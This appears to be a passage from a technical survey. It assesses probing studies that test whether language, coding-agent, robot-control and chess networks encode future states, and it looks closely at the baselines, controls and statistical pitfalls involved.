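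Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. That is the chance that two independent guesses between two names are both right, but the probe's answers need not be independent. A decoder could always pick the name in the first of the two swapped rules. In the example, it answers Pim in World 1 and Rok in World 2, and both are right. In another pair, the first of these rules may lead to the dead end, and both answers are wrong. If the order of the rules is random, this decoder gets half of all pairs right without any information about which continuation reaches the reward.

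| Decoder with no information about the answer | Accuracy per world | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer in both worlds | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin in each world | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Switches its answer between worlds | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In simulations of the third decoder, the planned rule detected a signal every time. Sion therefore switched to accuracy per world, which is 0.5 in all three cases, and adopted a test that doesn't assume independent answers. The test averages the difference from 0.5 within each family of related worlds, then randomly flips the signs of these averages many times and counts how often the result is as high as the real one. In 5,000 simulated datasets for each of two kinds of uninformed decoder, it gave false alarms 2.5% and 2.2% of the time, about as often as it should. Sion made this correction before recording any hidden states for the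 matched worlds, so the results can't have influenced it.

### Sensitivity controls and results

To avoid repeating the first mistake, Sion added sensitivity controls, which test whether a probe can detect something that should be there. In one control, the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen branch from among twelve names with an accuracy of at least 0.80. In the first round, with 2,000 worlds, the probe scored 0.479 on the unchosen continuation in the late condition. But it scored only 0.399 on the control, so Sion classed the result as inconclusive.

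The control score rose with more training data and was higher at layer 40 than at the layer used in the first round. Sion added 3,000 worlds, chose the layer by its score on the control, and evaluated the probe on new families. Guessing gives 0.5 in every row except the first.

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, among twelve names | 0.886 (0.855–0.915) | control, criterion set in advance |
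| Continuation on the chosen branch | 0.756 (0.720–0.795) | control, criterion set in advance |
| Continuation on the unchosen branch, late condition | 0.521 (0.480–0.557) | exploratory |
| Continuation on the unchosen branch, early condition | 0.703 (0.648–0.758) | exploratory |
| Continuation on the chosen branch, identical name vectors | 0.712 (0.596–0.827) | post hoc, 26 families |

The late result, from 141 families, doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 (p = 0.18). None of the results in the table come from a sealed test, so the original probe's failure is the only confirmatory result in the series.

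Both planned controls are easier than the late condition. In the earlier graphs, the chosen letter and the name vectors were sometimes enough to identify the first chosen state with 100% accuracy, without the hidden state before the answer. The score of 0.756 covers all versions of the worlds, including some where the name vectors differ within a pair. Neither control shows that the probe can detect a swap when the hidden state before the answer is the only evidence of it.

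The last row comes closest to showing this. In those 26 families, the name vectors on the chosen branch happened to be identical, and controls without the hidden state scored exactly 0.50. The probe scored 0.712, so it can apparently detect a swap on the chosen branch. In the 25 families that allowed a direct comparison, it was 26 points more accurate on the chosen branch than on the unchosen one. That would fit a model that keeps details of the route it chose and drops those of the other. But Sion picked out this subset after seeing the data, and enforced the late order only for the unchosen branch, so a real difference between the branches remains a hypothesis.

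In the early condition, the swapped rules come before the places where Gemma reads the candidate names as destinations, so the name vectors can reflect the swap. The probe's accuracy of 0.703 is well above 0.5, but a decoder with only the name vectors scored 0.445, and the best control without the individual hidden state scored 0.517. The probe therefore seems to need both the name vectors and the hidden state. The vector for Pim may record that Pim leads to Sil, while the hidden state before the answer helps to identify Sil as the way to the reward. So Gemma makes some information about the rejected branch available, though part of it may be stored where the prompt mentions the names, as in the task with objects in containers.

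### What the null result constrains

A p-value of 0.18 is not evidence that the effect is zero. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a p-value assumes there is no effect, so it can't measure support for that assumption. A confidence interval is more useful because it can exclude effects above a certain size. The upper end of the late interval is 0.557. If the hidden state revealed the answer in a fraction f of worlds and the probe guessed in the rest, its accuracy would be 0.5 + f/2. An accuracy of 0.557 corresponds to f = 11%, while the 0.712 on the chosen branch corresponds to 42%. The data therefore count against a strong signal that this probe can read, but they are compatible with a weak one. Halsey recommends deciding in advance which effects would be too small to matter, and Sion reports no such limit.

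The two late results, 0.479 and then 0.521, don't demonstrate absence either. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that researchers can almost always get two non-significant results in a row by making the samples small enough. The first result here also came from a probe that had failed its control.

A null result can be uninformative even when the controls succeed. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, describes a null result that was uninformative despite successful controls, because there were too few trials per person to detect any plausible effect. Sion did a similar calculation before deciding whether to run a sealed test of the matched worlds. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, a test with 600 new families would have detected the effect only about 35% of the time, so Sion didn't run it.

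The null result also covers only one model, one position, one layer and one kind of probe. Sion chose layer 40 because the first chosen state was easiest to read there, but the unchosen continuation might be easier to read at another layer. Gemma could also store the information at the position of the swapped rules and never copy it to the last position. The analysis leaves out the worlds where Gemma chose wrongly, about 27% of the total.

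A model could also produce this null result without ignoring the branch it rejects, by following that branch to its end, comparing the rewards and keeping only the comparison. To choose between A and B, Gemma needs to know how much reward B can bring, but not whether the route there goes through Pim or Rok, and the swap leaves B's value unchanged. However, Gemma doesn't need the continuation on the chosen branch to answer with a letter either, and the probe could apparently read that one. To find out whether this difference between the branches is real, Sion proposes a new study with the same rule order and controls on both branches, and a fresh sealed test.

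## Coding agents and the outcome of later edits

In the experiments with grids, blocks and graphs, the prompt described the whole environment and often the goal state too. Coding agents work in environments much too large to describe in full in a prompt. A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands on a computer and returns the output. Given a description of a fault in a software project, it searches the files, edits some of them, runs tests and decides when to stop. The environment state is the project's code at a given step. Silva and colleagues probed two such agents for whether the code would pass its tests many steps later. They concluded that the agents anticipate the outcome of their edits up to about 25 steps ahead, and call this range the latent programming horizon.

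### Runs and labels

The team ran two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the same simple agent program on two benchmarks of real software repair tasks. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which uses only Python, and all 731 in the harder SWE-bench Pro, which covers several programming languages. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. This produced 22,714 trajectories (complete runs), with a median of 52 steps and two edits. The team saved the hidden state at every fifth token the models wrote, 22.4 million in all.

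After each edit, the team checked four properties of the program:

- **Well-formedness:** the code parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** the code passes the benchmark's tests.
- **Partial correctness:** fewer tests fail than at the start of the task.
- **Regression:** at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

Each label applies until the next edit, and positions before the first edit have the original program's label. For each k, a separate linear probe predicted the label k steps later from a single hidden state. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

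The team scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen position where the property holds above a randomly chosen one where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes for whether the current program was fully correct reached 0.83 at the best layer with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna on both benchmarks. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other still scored 0.65 to 0.78. When the team retrained the probes on shuffled labels, no score exceeded 0.51.

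For the horizon experiment, the team dropped the last 50 steps of every run so that each k used the same positions. This excluded the 46% of runs with fewer than 50 steps. The approximate scores for full correctness with Laguna were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores fall steeply for about 25 steps and then level off. The 25-step horizon marks this bend in the curve, not the distance at which the score reaches chance, though little signal is left on Verified by then. The team reports no margin of error for the 0.52. Hidden states from the same task share much of their history, so the effective sample is far smaller than the number of hidden states.

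### When the later label is the present one

In 38% of the trajectories, the model made at most one edit, so the label could change at most once. In any run, the label can't change after the last edit. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long code stays correct by testing agents' code after every step. It also used Laguna on SWE-bench Verified, but with a different agent program and a limit of 250 steps. Among runs that reached correct code at some point, the first edit was already correct in 70%, and the code then stayed correct to the end in 84%. The median solved run first passed the tests at step 38 and continued for another 57 steps, mostly spent checking code that already worked.

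A probe that reads only the present label can therefore predict later ones. Let $A_0$ be its AUC for the present label. Among the positions where the program passes k steps later, let $p_k$ be the share where it passes already. If passing programs never break, and the probe's errors are unrelated to later changes, its AUC for the later label is

$$A_k = \tfrac{1}{2} + p_k\left(A_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

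Without any look-ahead, the observed scores at 25 steps would require $p_{25}$ to be about 19% on Verified and 47% on Pro. Consider a run of 95 steps that first passes at step 38, like the median solved run that Cim and colleagues report. The horizon experiment would keep its first 45 steps. At 33 of these, the program passes 25 steps later, and at 8 of those 33 (24%) it already passes. In runs like this one, a probe for the present label would score about 0.57 at 25 steps, slightly more than the 0.55 that Silva and colleagues measured on Verified. Someone who knew the true present label would score 0.62. The 47% needed for Pro is well above 24%, so persistence may explain only part of that result.

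This estimate is rough because the two teams' runs differ in length and in the agent program. An exact current-state baseline would be better, but the horizon paper doesn't include one in its main text or appendix. The appendix repeats the experiment with horizons of up to 15 steps, which keeps at least 90% of the runs, and the curve has the same shape. Excluding short runs therefore can't be the cause of the curve, but persistence still could be. Silva and colleagues have published their trajectories, so anyone could compute the baseline without running an agent.

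A probe could also score well by detecting only whether the model has made an edit. The benchmark's tests check for the repair, so the original program fails them, and full correctness is always 0 before the first edit. Suppose half of all positions come before the first edit, and the program passes at half of the others. The probe would rank every passing position above the two thirds of failing positions that come before the first edit, and tie it with the remaining third. Its AUC would be 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.83, equal to the best reported score, although the probe has no information about whether any edit is right.

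The true proportions may be different, but the agents spend a long time reading before they edit. Cim and colleagues found that the first edit came at a median of step 36 in the Laguna runs on Verified that reached a correct program. The horizon experiment uses only the early part of each run, so many of its positions should come from before the first edit. This may be why its scores for the present label, 0.77 and 0.82, are higher than the 0.73 for complete runs, though Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to a different test set.

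The shuffled-label control doesn't test for any of this, because shuffling breaks the label's connection to the present program, the run's progress and the task all at once. Silva and colleagues also report shuffled scores only for the present label, not for later steps.

### Easy and hard tasks

The effect of persistence should weaken as k grows, but a task's difficulty stays the same throughout the run, so difficulty could produce the plateau. No task appears in both training and test data, so a probe can't memorize which tasks a model solves, but it can learn what hard tasks have in common.

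*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate reaches an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within each task its AUC is exactly 0.50, because every attempt at the same task gets the same score.

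The well-formedness scores suggest that probes pick up such differences between tasks. With Laguna on Pro, the probe scored 0.76 after the network's first layer, close to its best of 0.78. On Verified, no probe exceeded 0.59, and those transferred from Pro scored close to chance. Silva and colleagues point out that code on Verified almost always parses, which leaves few failures to learn from. But Pro mixes programming languages. If code in some languages fails the check more often, the probe may mostly have detected the language, as the early layer's high score suggests.

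The transfer between benchmarks in predicting full correctness is better evidence, because those predictions are less likely to rely on cues specific to one set of projects. They could still rely on general signs of difficulty, or of whether the model has made an edit, since both would carry over to new projects.

### Predicting success from the prompt

Several experiments have tested whether a model's success can be predicted before it writes anything. The hidden state then can't contain information about how an attempt is going, so any accurate prediction must be based on the task and the model's general ability to solve it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming problems and probed the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The probe predicted whether the model's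 first program would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. The AUC was still 0.84 after Di Cicco removed from the hidden states everything that prompt length could predict linearly.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, got between 0.67 and 0.91 on programming problems, depending on the model. A simple predictor that used only the problem's words reached up to 0.86. On mathematics problems, the hidden states predicted a model's failures better than ratings of how hard the problems are for people. The models seem to encode which problems are hard for them in particular, so a baseline built from the text alone may underestimate the role of difficulty. The effect also appears outside code and mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia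 questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the probes also predicted success on other tests of knowledge.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted which agents would solve which unseen tasks on the two benchmarks that Silva and colleagues used. With only the problem description as task information, the predictions reached an AUC of 0.79 on Verified and 0.72 on Pro. Much of this came from differences between agents, since the agents' average success rates alone gave 0.72 and 0.66. The description therefore added 0.07 and 0.06, which is a modest gain, though a plateau of 0.52 or 0.60 is also modest.

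A programming horizon, as Silva and colleagues define it, requires information about particular edits the agent has not yet made. A model whose hidden state indicates likely failure arguably represents the future, but that forecast would be the same in every attempt at the task and at every step, so it does not meet their definition.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Comparing repeated attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems to re-examine the idea that a model's first few tokens can be used to predict whether its answer will be right. After four tokens, a probe had an AUC of 0.85 across problems, but its AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance level, when Bulut compared attempts at the same problem. This comparison used the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers.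 Probes designed to find differences between attempts reached at most 0.56, and most of that signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the same comparison on the Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had published. They probed the hidden states after one, three, five and ten steps to predict whether the run would succeed. Within tasks, the average AUC was 0.51 for both models. Across tasks, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and steps so far beat the best Laguna probe by 3 to 9 points.

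This weakens the case for a long horizon but doesn't refute it. The probes had to predict the final outcome rather than the label 25 steps later, and they used only the first ten steps. To save memory, the team also left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens, although the median run in the whole dataset has 36,000. The Laguna data make a within-task AUC of 0.554 or more unlikely, but they don't rule out a weaker signal. Predictors based on the agents' visible behavior reached a within-task AUC of 0.66 when given the complete run, so information about a particular attempt does build up over time.

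Other results suggest that hidden states reflect more than difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to question difficulty in predicting correctness across questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.81 and 0.86 for predicting failure after an agent's first round in a text-based crafting game. In an online shopping task, the AUC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. Fixed differences in difficulty can't easily explain this rise, unless the model takes a few rounds to discover how hard the task is. Neither paper's result concerns the outcome of a particular later edit.

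### A fairer test of the horizon

A test that separates anticipation from persistence would take only positions where the program currently fails and use a probe to predict which of these programs will pass 25 steps later. Copying the present label would then give an AUC of exactly 0.5. The test should also compare attempts at the same task and the same step, so that the probe can't use task difficulty or the progress of the run. The published data allow this comparison for many tasks. On Verified, Laguna had both successes and failures on 203 of the 500 tasks, and Qwen on 174.

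A simpler check would be to train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the task description and use it alone to predict the label at every later step. If the probe matched the plateau, later hidden states would have added nothing to the prediction at those distances.

Even if a probe predicts the outcome of later edits, its information may come from the agent's own text. An agent often writes down a planned change several steps before making it, and the output of its tests shows how well the current program works. Silva and colleagues define a latent program representation as independent of the tokens the agent has written or will write, but they don't compare their probes with a baseline that predicts from those tokens. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a reason to make that comparison. When models wrote conclusions from a set of premises, ten surface features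 of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness 12 to 13 points better than a 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they changed nothing inside the models, so their results don't show that the agents use the information when they choose an action. To test that, they propose pushing the hidden states along a probe's direction and measuring how the next edit changes. If that direction mainly tracks difficulty or progress, the push might make the agent edit or stop sooner without making its edits better. The experiment would therefore need to measure whether the edited program passes its tests.

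## A robot-control model and the next camera images

A robot changes its surroundings at almost every step, while a coding agent changes its environment only when it edits a file. Researchers train robot models on recorded trajectories and can compare each hidden state with the next camera images.

An early study of models trained on trajectories used BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, trained a transformer to predict the agent's next action from the instruction, the starting layout and the actions so far. They left out later layouts, except that half of the time in training they included the last one before the goal. They then tested whether a nonlinear probe could recover the layout after the latest action. The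 probe located the agent with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for an untrained network and 7.4% for copying the starting position. For the types of objects on the whole board, it scored 64.4 out of 100, well below the 82.2 for copying the starting layout, which scores high because few squares ever change. The input already contained every action that led to the probed layout, so the study, like the original work on Othello-GPT, concerns the present state.

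### The change in the image as a target

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenVLA encodes information about the future. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement of a robot arm. It was trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations and was never scored on predicting later images. The team used 400 episodes (66,931 steps) from LIBERO, a four-part collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

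OpenVLA divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Molinari and colleagues averaged these vectors to get a single embedding $e_t$ for the image at step t. They also averaged the hidden states across positions at four layers, and trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict from them how the embedding would change:

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t, \qquad K = 1, 3, 10, 30.$$

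The target is the change in the embedding because consecutive images are nearly identical. A prediction that just copies the present embedding amounts to predicting no change, so it gets no credit.

The score, R², is the share of the target's variation that the prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always predicting the average change, and negative for anything worse. The best probes scored as follows.

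| Part of LIBERO | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.515 |
| Goal | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| Spatial | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.621 |
| Object | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.551 | 0.667 |

In 12 of the 16 cases, the best probe received the present embedding as well as the hidden state, so these scores don't measure the hidden state alone. Probes with hidden states scored higher than probes that received only the embedding in every case, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. But the baseline scores appear only in a plot, so the size of the difference is hard to tell. The comparison also slightly favors the probes with hidden states, since the team could pick the best of several layers and inputs for them.

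For the permutation tests, the team took the 123 of 128 probes that had scored above zero and retrained each on 100 random shuffles of the labels. The retrained probes showed no predictive ability. This rules out a chance fit, but a probe that used only information about the present image could pass the same test. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA encodes an internal world model, meaning some information about how its environment changes from one state to the next.

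### Why longer horizons score higher

Scores rise with distance here, whereas they fell in the Karel and coding experiments. Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise to noise, which makes up most of the difference between two consecutive embeddings. Over 30 steps, the scene changes enough to outweigh the noise.

That is plausible, but it means only that the probes explain a larger share of a larger change. Their errors may still grow. In *W2A* (2026), which trains a robot model to reproduce internal features of a separate model of the world, a probe for the positions of the gripper and objects was off by 5.9 pixels for the present image, 8.2 five steps ahead and 13.1 ten steps ahead.

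Subtracting the present embedding also raises the score at long horizons. Suppose one number in the embedding records how far the arm is extended. If the arm is fully extended now, it will probably be less extended 30 steps later, so a forecast that it will move back toward its average position is usually right. Let $\rho_K$ be the correlation between this number now and K steps later, and assume that its average and spread stay constant over time. The best linear forecast of the change from the present value alone then scores

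$$R^2 = \frac{1 - \rho_K}{2}.$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives a score of 0.01, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25, and no correlation gives 0.5, so the score rises as the present becomes less related to the future. At long horizons, a predictor that uses only the present and the average can get halfway to a perfect score, so an R² above zero is not the direct sign of predictive power over future states that Molinari and colleagues take it to be. The embedding baseline benefits in the same way, so only the lead over that baseline counts as evidence.

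Familiar tasks also make later images easier to predict, because a probe that can detect how far a task has gone can learn from its own training data what usually happens next. The episodes average about 167 steps, so 30 steps is nearly a fifth of a task. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed another robot model, $\pi_{0.5}$, for the fraction of the task remaining, and a linear probe reached an R² of 0.95. The probe's output hardly changed when they replaced the object named in the instruction, so it apparently relied on the image alone.

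### The planned movement as a rival explanation

OpenVLA computes its next movement from its hidden states. If the arm is about to move left, the next image will show it further left, and a probe that can read the planned movement can learn this rule. The image embedding doesn't contain the planned movement. None of the baselines received the movement or the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the hidden states represent the future scene or only the next action. To measure the gain $G_k$ defined earlier, both predictors would need the action as an input.

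The objection also applies at longer horizons. The image 30 steps later depends on 30 movements, but an arm reaching for a mug tends to keep going in the same direction. *AdaPolicy* (2026) suggests that information about actions can help predict positions many steps ahead. This robot model learns to predict its next block of actions as well as the current one. A linear probe on its hidden states predicted positions 48 steps ahead with an error of 9.44 pixels, compared with 16.11 for a version trained to predict features of future images instead and 17.62 for a version trained to predict neither.

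It is less clear how much of the planned movement Molinari and colleagues' probes could decode. They averaged hidden states over positions they describe as image patches. If the patches come before the instruction in the input, their hidden states can't reflect the instruction or the model's final choice, only what can be predicted from the scene about the next movement. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* also reports that linear probes separate action-relevant features poorly in OpenVLA.

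The comparison between versions of the model is inconclusive. In an early checkpoint, the embedding sometimes beat the hidden states, which the team takes as a hint that the world model emerges during training. But the action explanation could also account for this, because a better-trained model should plan better movements. In versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, the hidden states led by less than in the general model. That counts somewhat against the action explanation, because fine-tuning should bring the planned movements closer to those in the episodes and so increase the lead.

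The averaging could also explain the result without any plan or forecast in the model. An average over patches keeps information about what is in the scene but can lose much of the information about where things are. Inside the network, attention can compare the patches before the team averages them, so the averaged hidden state may record that the gripper is directly above the mug. That fact about the present helps predict the next image, and the baseline may have lost it. A stricter baseline would use the separate patches, or the object positions stored in the simulator, together with the instruction and the planned movement.

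### What the theorem covers

Molinari and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect that probes can recover the future. They treat the robot and its surroundings as a closed loop in which each embedding determines the next, $e_{t+1} = F(e_t)$. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ takes any quantity g that one can compute from an embedding and gives its value one step later:

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(e_t) = g(e_{t+1}).$$

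Applying the operator K times gives the value K steps later. The operator is linear even when F is not, so a weighted sum of the right features can predict future values.

Consider a joint that turns 10 degrees per step and is now at angle θ. After K steps,

$$\cos(\theta + 10^\circ K) = \cos(10^\circ K)\cos\theta - \sin(10^\circ K)\sin\theta.$$

For a given K, cos(10°K) and sin(10°K) are fixed numbers, so a linear probe that receives cos θ and sin θ can learn them from examples and then predict the joint's position perfectly, at any horizon. These inputs describe only the present angle, and the probe learns the joint's motion through the regression.

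The theorem extends this to more complicated systems, assuming that the features belong to a set rich enough to approximate any quantity one could compute from the embedding. Regression then recovers any such quantity K steps ahead, but only in the limit of infinitely many features and unlimited data. OpenVLA's hidden states have only 4,096 numbers, and Molinari and colleagues call the use of its activations a pragmatic heuristic. Polynomials can also satisfy the theorem's assumption, and the proof doesn't depend on OpenVLA's training. A random-network baseline would show whether OpenVLA's features predict the future better than arbitrary ones, but the study compares OpenVLA only with other trained versions.

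Under the closed-loop assumption, the present embedding determines everything that follows, so the hidden states can beat the embedding baseline only by making the same information easier to extract.

### Probes that receive the action

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave their probes the action as an input. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs eight movements at a time, and took the hidden states at the positions that produce those movements. When they fed saved hidden states back into the final part of the network, it produced exactly the same movements, so these states fully determine the movements.

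The team used a LIBERO task in which the arm has to put two mugs on two plates. For each of 404 moments in the recorded runs, they restored the simulator to that moment's state 32 times and ran a different sequence of eight movements each time. One sequence was the model's own, and the other 31 were variations of it. The same hidden state was therefore paired with many different outcomes. The probes had to predict how far each mug would move in each of three directions.

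| What the linear probe used | R² for mug movement |
|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 0.66–0.91 |
| Hidden state plus movements, with separate effects | 0.80–0.95 |
| Hidden state and movements, with interacting effects | 0.90–0.98 |

The top row shows how well a probe can do without receiving the action. Jeong and colleagues explain that this probe already captures the effect of the model's own movements, because the hidden state determines those movements. The probe in the bottom row allows the same movement to have different effects in different states. For example, raising the arm lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

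Jeong and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes what an action will do to the objects. The hidden state could also encode just whether the gripper is holding the mug, with the probe learning the consequences from its training data. The team's comparisons control for the action but not for the present state, so they can't separate these readings. Only a baseline given the true present positions and the movements could do that.

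*Towards VLA-Dreamer (2026)* proposes training a world model on a robot model's image embeddings. It still treats whether robot models contain a usable model of how the world changes as an open question.

### Models trained to predict images

OpenVLA was an interesting case because it was trained only to predict actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts such models with world-action models, which also learn to predict future observations. World-action models are a useful comparison because one would expect a model trained to predict the future to contain information about it.

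Some probing studies of models that predict future images test only whether the models encode the present state. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two models trained to predict the next frames of the video games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position reached an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Probes on raw pixels, an untrained model and shuffled labels all scored below zero. In IRIS, however, probes on the frame encoder's output already reached 0.83, before the transformer that predicts later frames had processed it. Zhang notes that single-frame probes can't fully assess what the transformer adds over time.

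In W2A, training on world-model features reduced the probe's error by only 0.5 pixels for the present image, but by 10.7 pixels (from 23.8 to 13.1) ten steps ahead. A better encoding of the present is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although better-planned movements might.

*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the OpenVLA study. They trained two versions of Fast-WAM, a world-action model that generates no future images when it controls the robot. One version learned from both actions and future frames, the other from actions alone. They then used probes to predict the change in pooled image features in LIBERO episodes, much the same target that Molinari and colleagues used. Probes on the version trained with future frames scored higher, and the gap grew in deeper layers. A return to the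 average can't by itself explain the difference, because both versions had the same architecture and training data.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information to choose its actions. They subtracted from the target whatever a linear formula could predict from the true actions and the robot's own position readings. They then found the directions in the hidden states that predicted the remainder, and erased them from the input to the action-generating part of the network. They measured the resulting change in actions as a fraction of the change caused by rerunning the model with new random noise. In the groups of layers they report between layers 8 and 25, this fraction was 0.23 to 0.44, compared with 0.17 to 0.39 when they erased the same number of random directions. The largest difference within one group was 0.44 compared with 0.25.

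So the action generator made little use of the information about the future that the probes could read. The remainder may also include facts about the present scene, because the team subtracted only what the actions and the robot's position could predict. Even then, the action generator would still have made little use of the erased information.

Wang and colleagues changed this by adding a component that extracts information from the image features and passes it to the action generator at each step. Erasing the same kind of information in the middle layers then changed the actions markedly. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera position, training on future frames raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points in the original model and by 15.6 points, to 72.0%, in the model with the new component.

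Probe scores alone would be a poor guide to such differences. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four world models had probe scores (R²) within 0.03 of one another on a simulated pushing task, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

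## Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, provides much stronger evidence of look-ahead than Fast-WAM, a robot model trained to predict images. When researchers interfere with what Leela's network stores about a later move, its preference for the current move often changes. Fast-WAM originally made little use of those predictions when choosing its movements.

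### A network that reads one board

Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. In the experiments, the search is switched off and only the network's policy output is studied, which assigns a probability to every legal move. A bot that plays from this output alone has earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which puts it far above most amateurs but below the best human players.

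The network is a 15-layer transformer that takes a single board as input, with each of the 64 squares as a token. The original network also receives the seven preceding positions, but some of the experiments use a version that plays equally well without them. Attention can carry information from any square to any other. To score a move, the policy output combines the last hidden states of only the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The squares involved in a later move are therefore a natural place to look for information about that move.

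For each position in the training games, an earlier Leela network guided a search through possible continuations. The share of the search that went to each move became the new network's target probability for that move. The target for the present move thus reflects positions several moves later, so information about the future directly helps the present prediction. Pre-caching plays no part, because the network carries nothing over from one board to the next. This training encourages looking ahead, but the network could also learn to recognize the kinds of position in which a particular move usually does well.

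The input is the complete current board, so the input-only and current-state baselines are the same. In a puzzle with one forced line, every later move can be worked out from the board with enough computation. A probe can therefore show only how much of that computation the network has already done.

### Patching the square of a later move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the solver's second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

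The team wanted positions that simple rules of thumb can't solve, so they dropped every puzzle that a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters instead of 109 million, had a fair chance of solving. They also dropped puzzles in which the full network gave any of the solver's moves less than 50% probability, since they saw no reason to expect it to represent a line it didn't find. They required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

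Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different input. To create that input, the team tried altering each board slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the small network. Then they ran the full network on the original board, replacing the hidden state of one square at one layer with the corresponding one from the altered board.

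They measured the damage as the drop in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, patching the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, lowered them by 0.55 on average. In early layers the altered square mattered most, and in late layers the landing square of the first move did, as one would expect from how the policy output works.

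The comparison is demanding because the 0.55 comes from the worst of 61 squares in each puzzle. It shows that the choice of the knight move depends on something stored at h4, where the knight neither starts nor lands, but it doesn't show what is stored there. For example, if a black piece guards h4 on the altered board, the patch may carry only that fact about the current position.

### Connections between squares

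Each layer has 24 parallel attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes how much information to bring from one to the other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. It often brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square (from h4 to g6 in the example). In 29.8% of puzzles, this was the strongest of the head's 4,096 connections.

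Setting that one connection to zero lowered the winning move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. The connection is crucial in a minority of puzzles, but in most puzzles the network must have other routes or methods.

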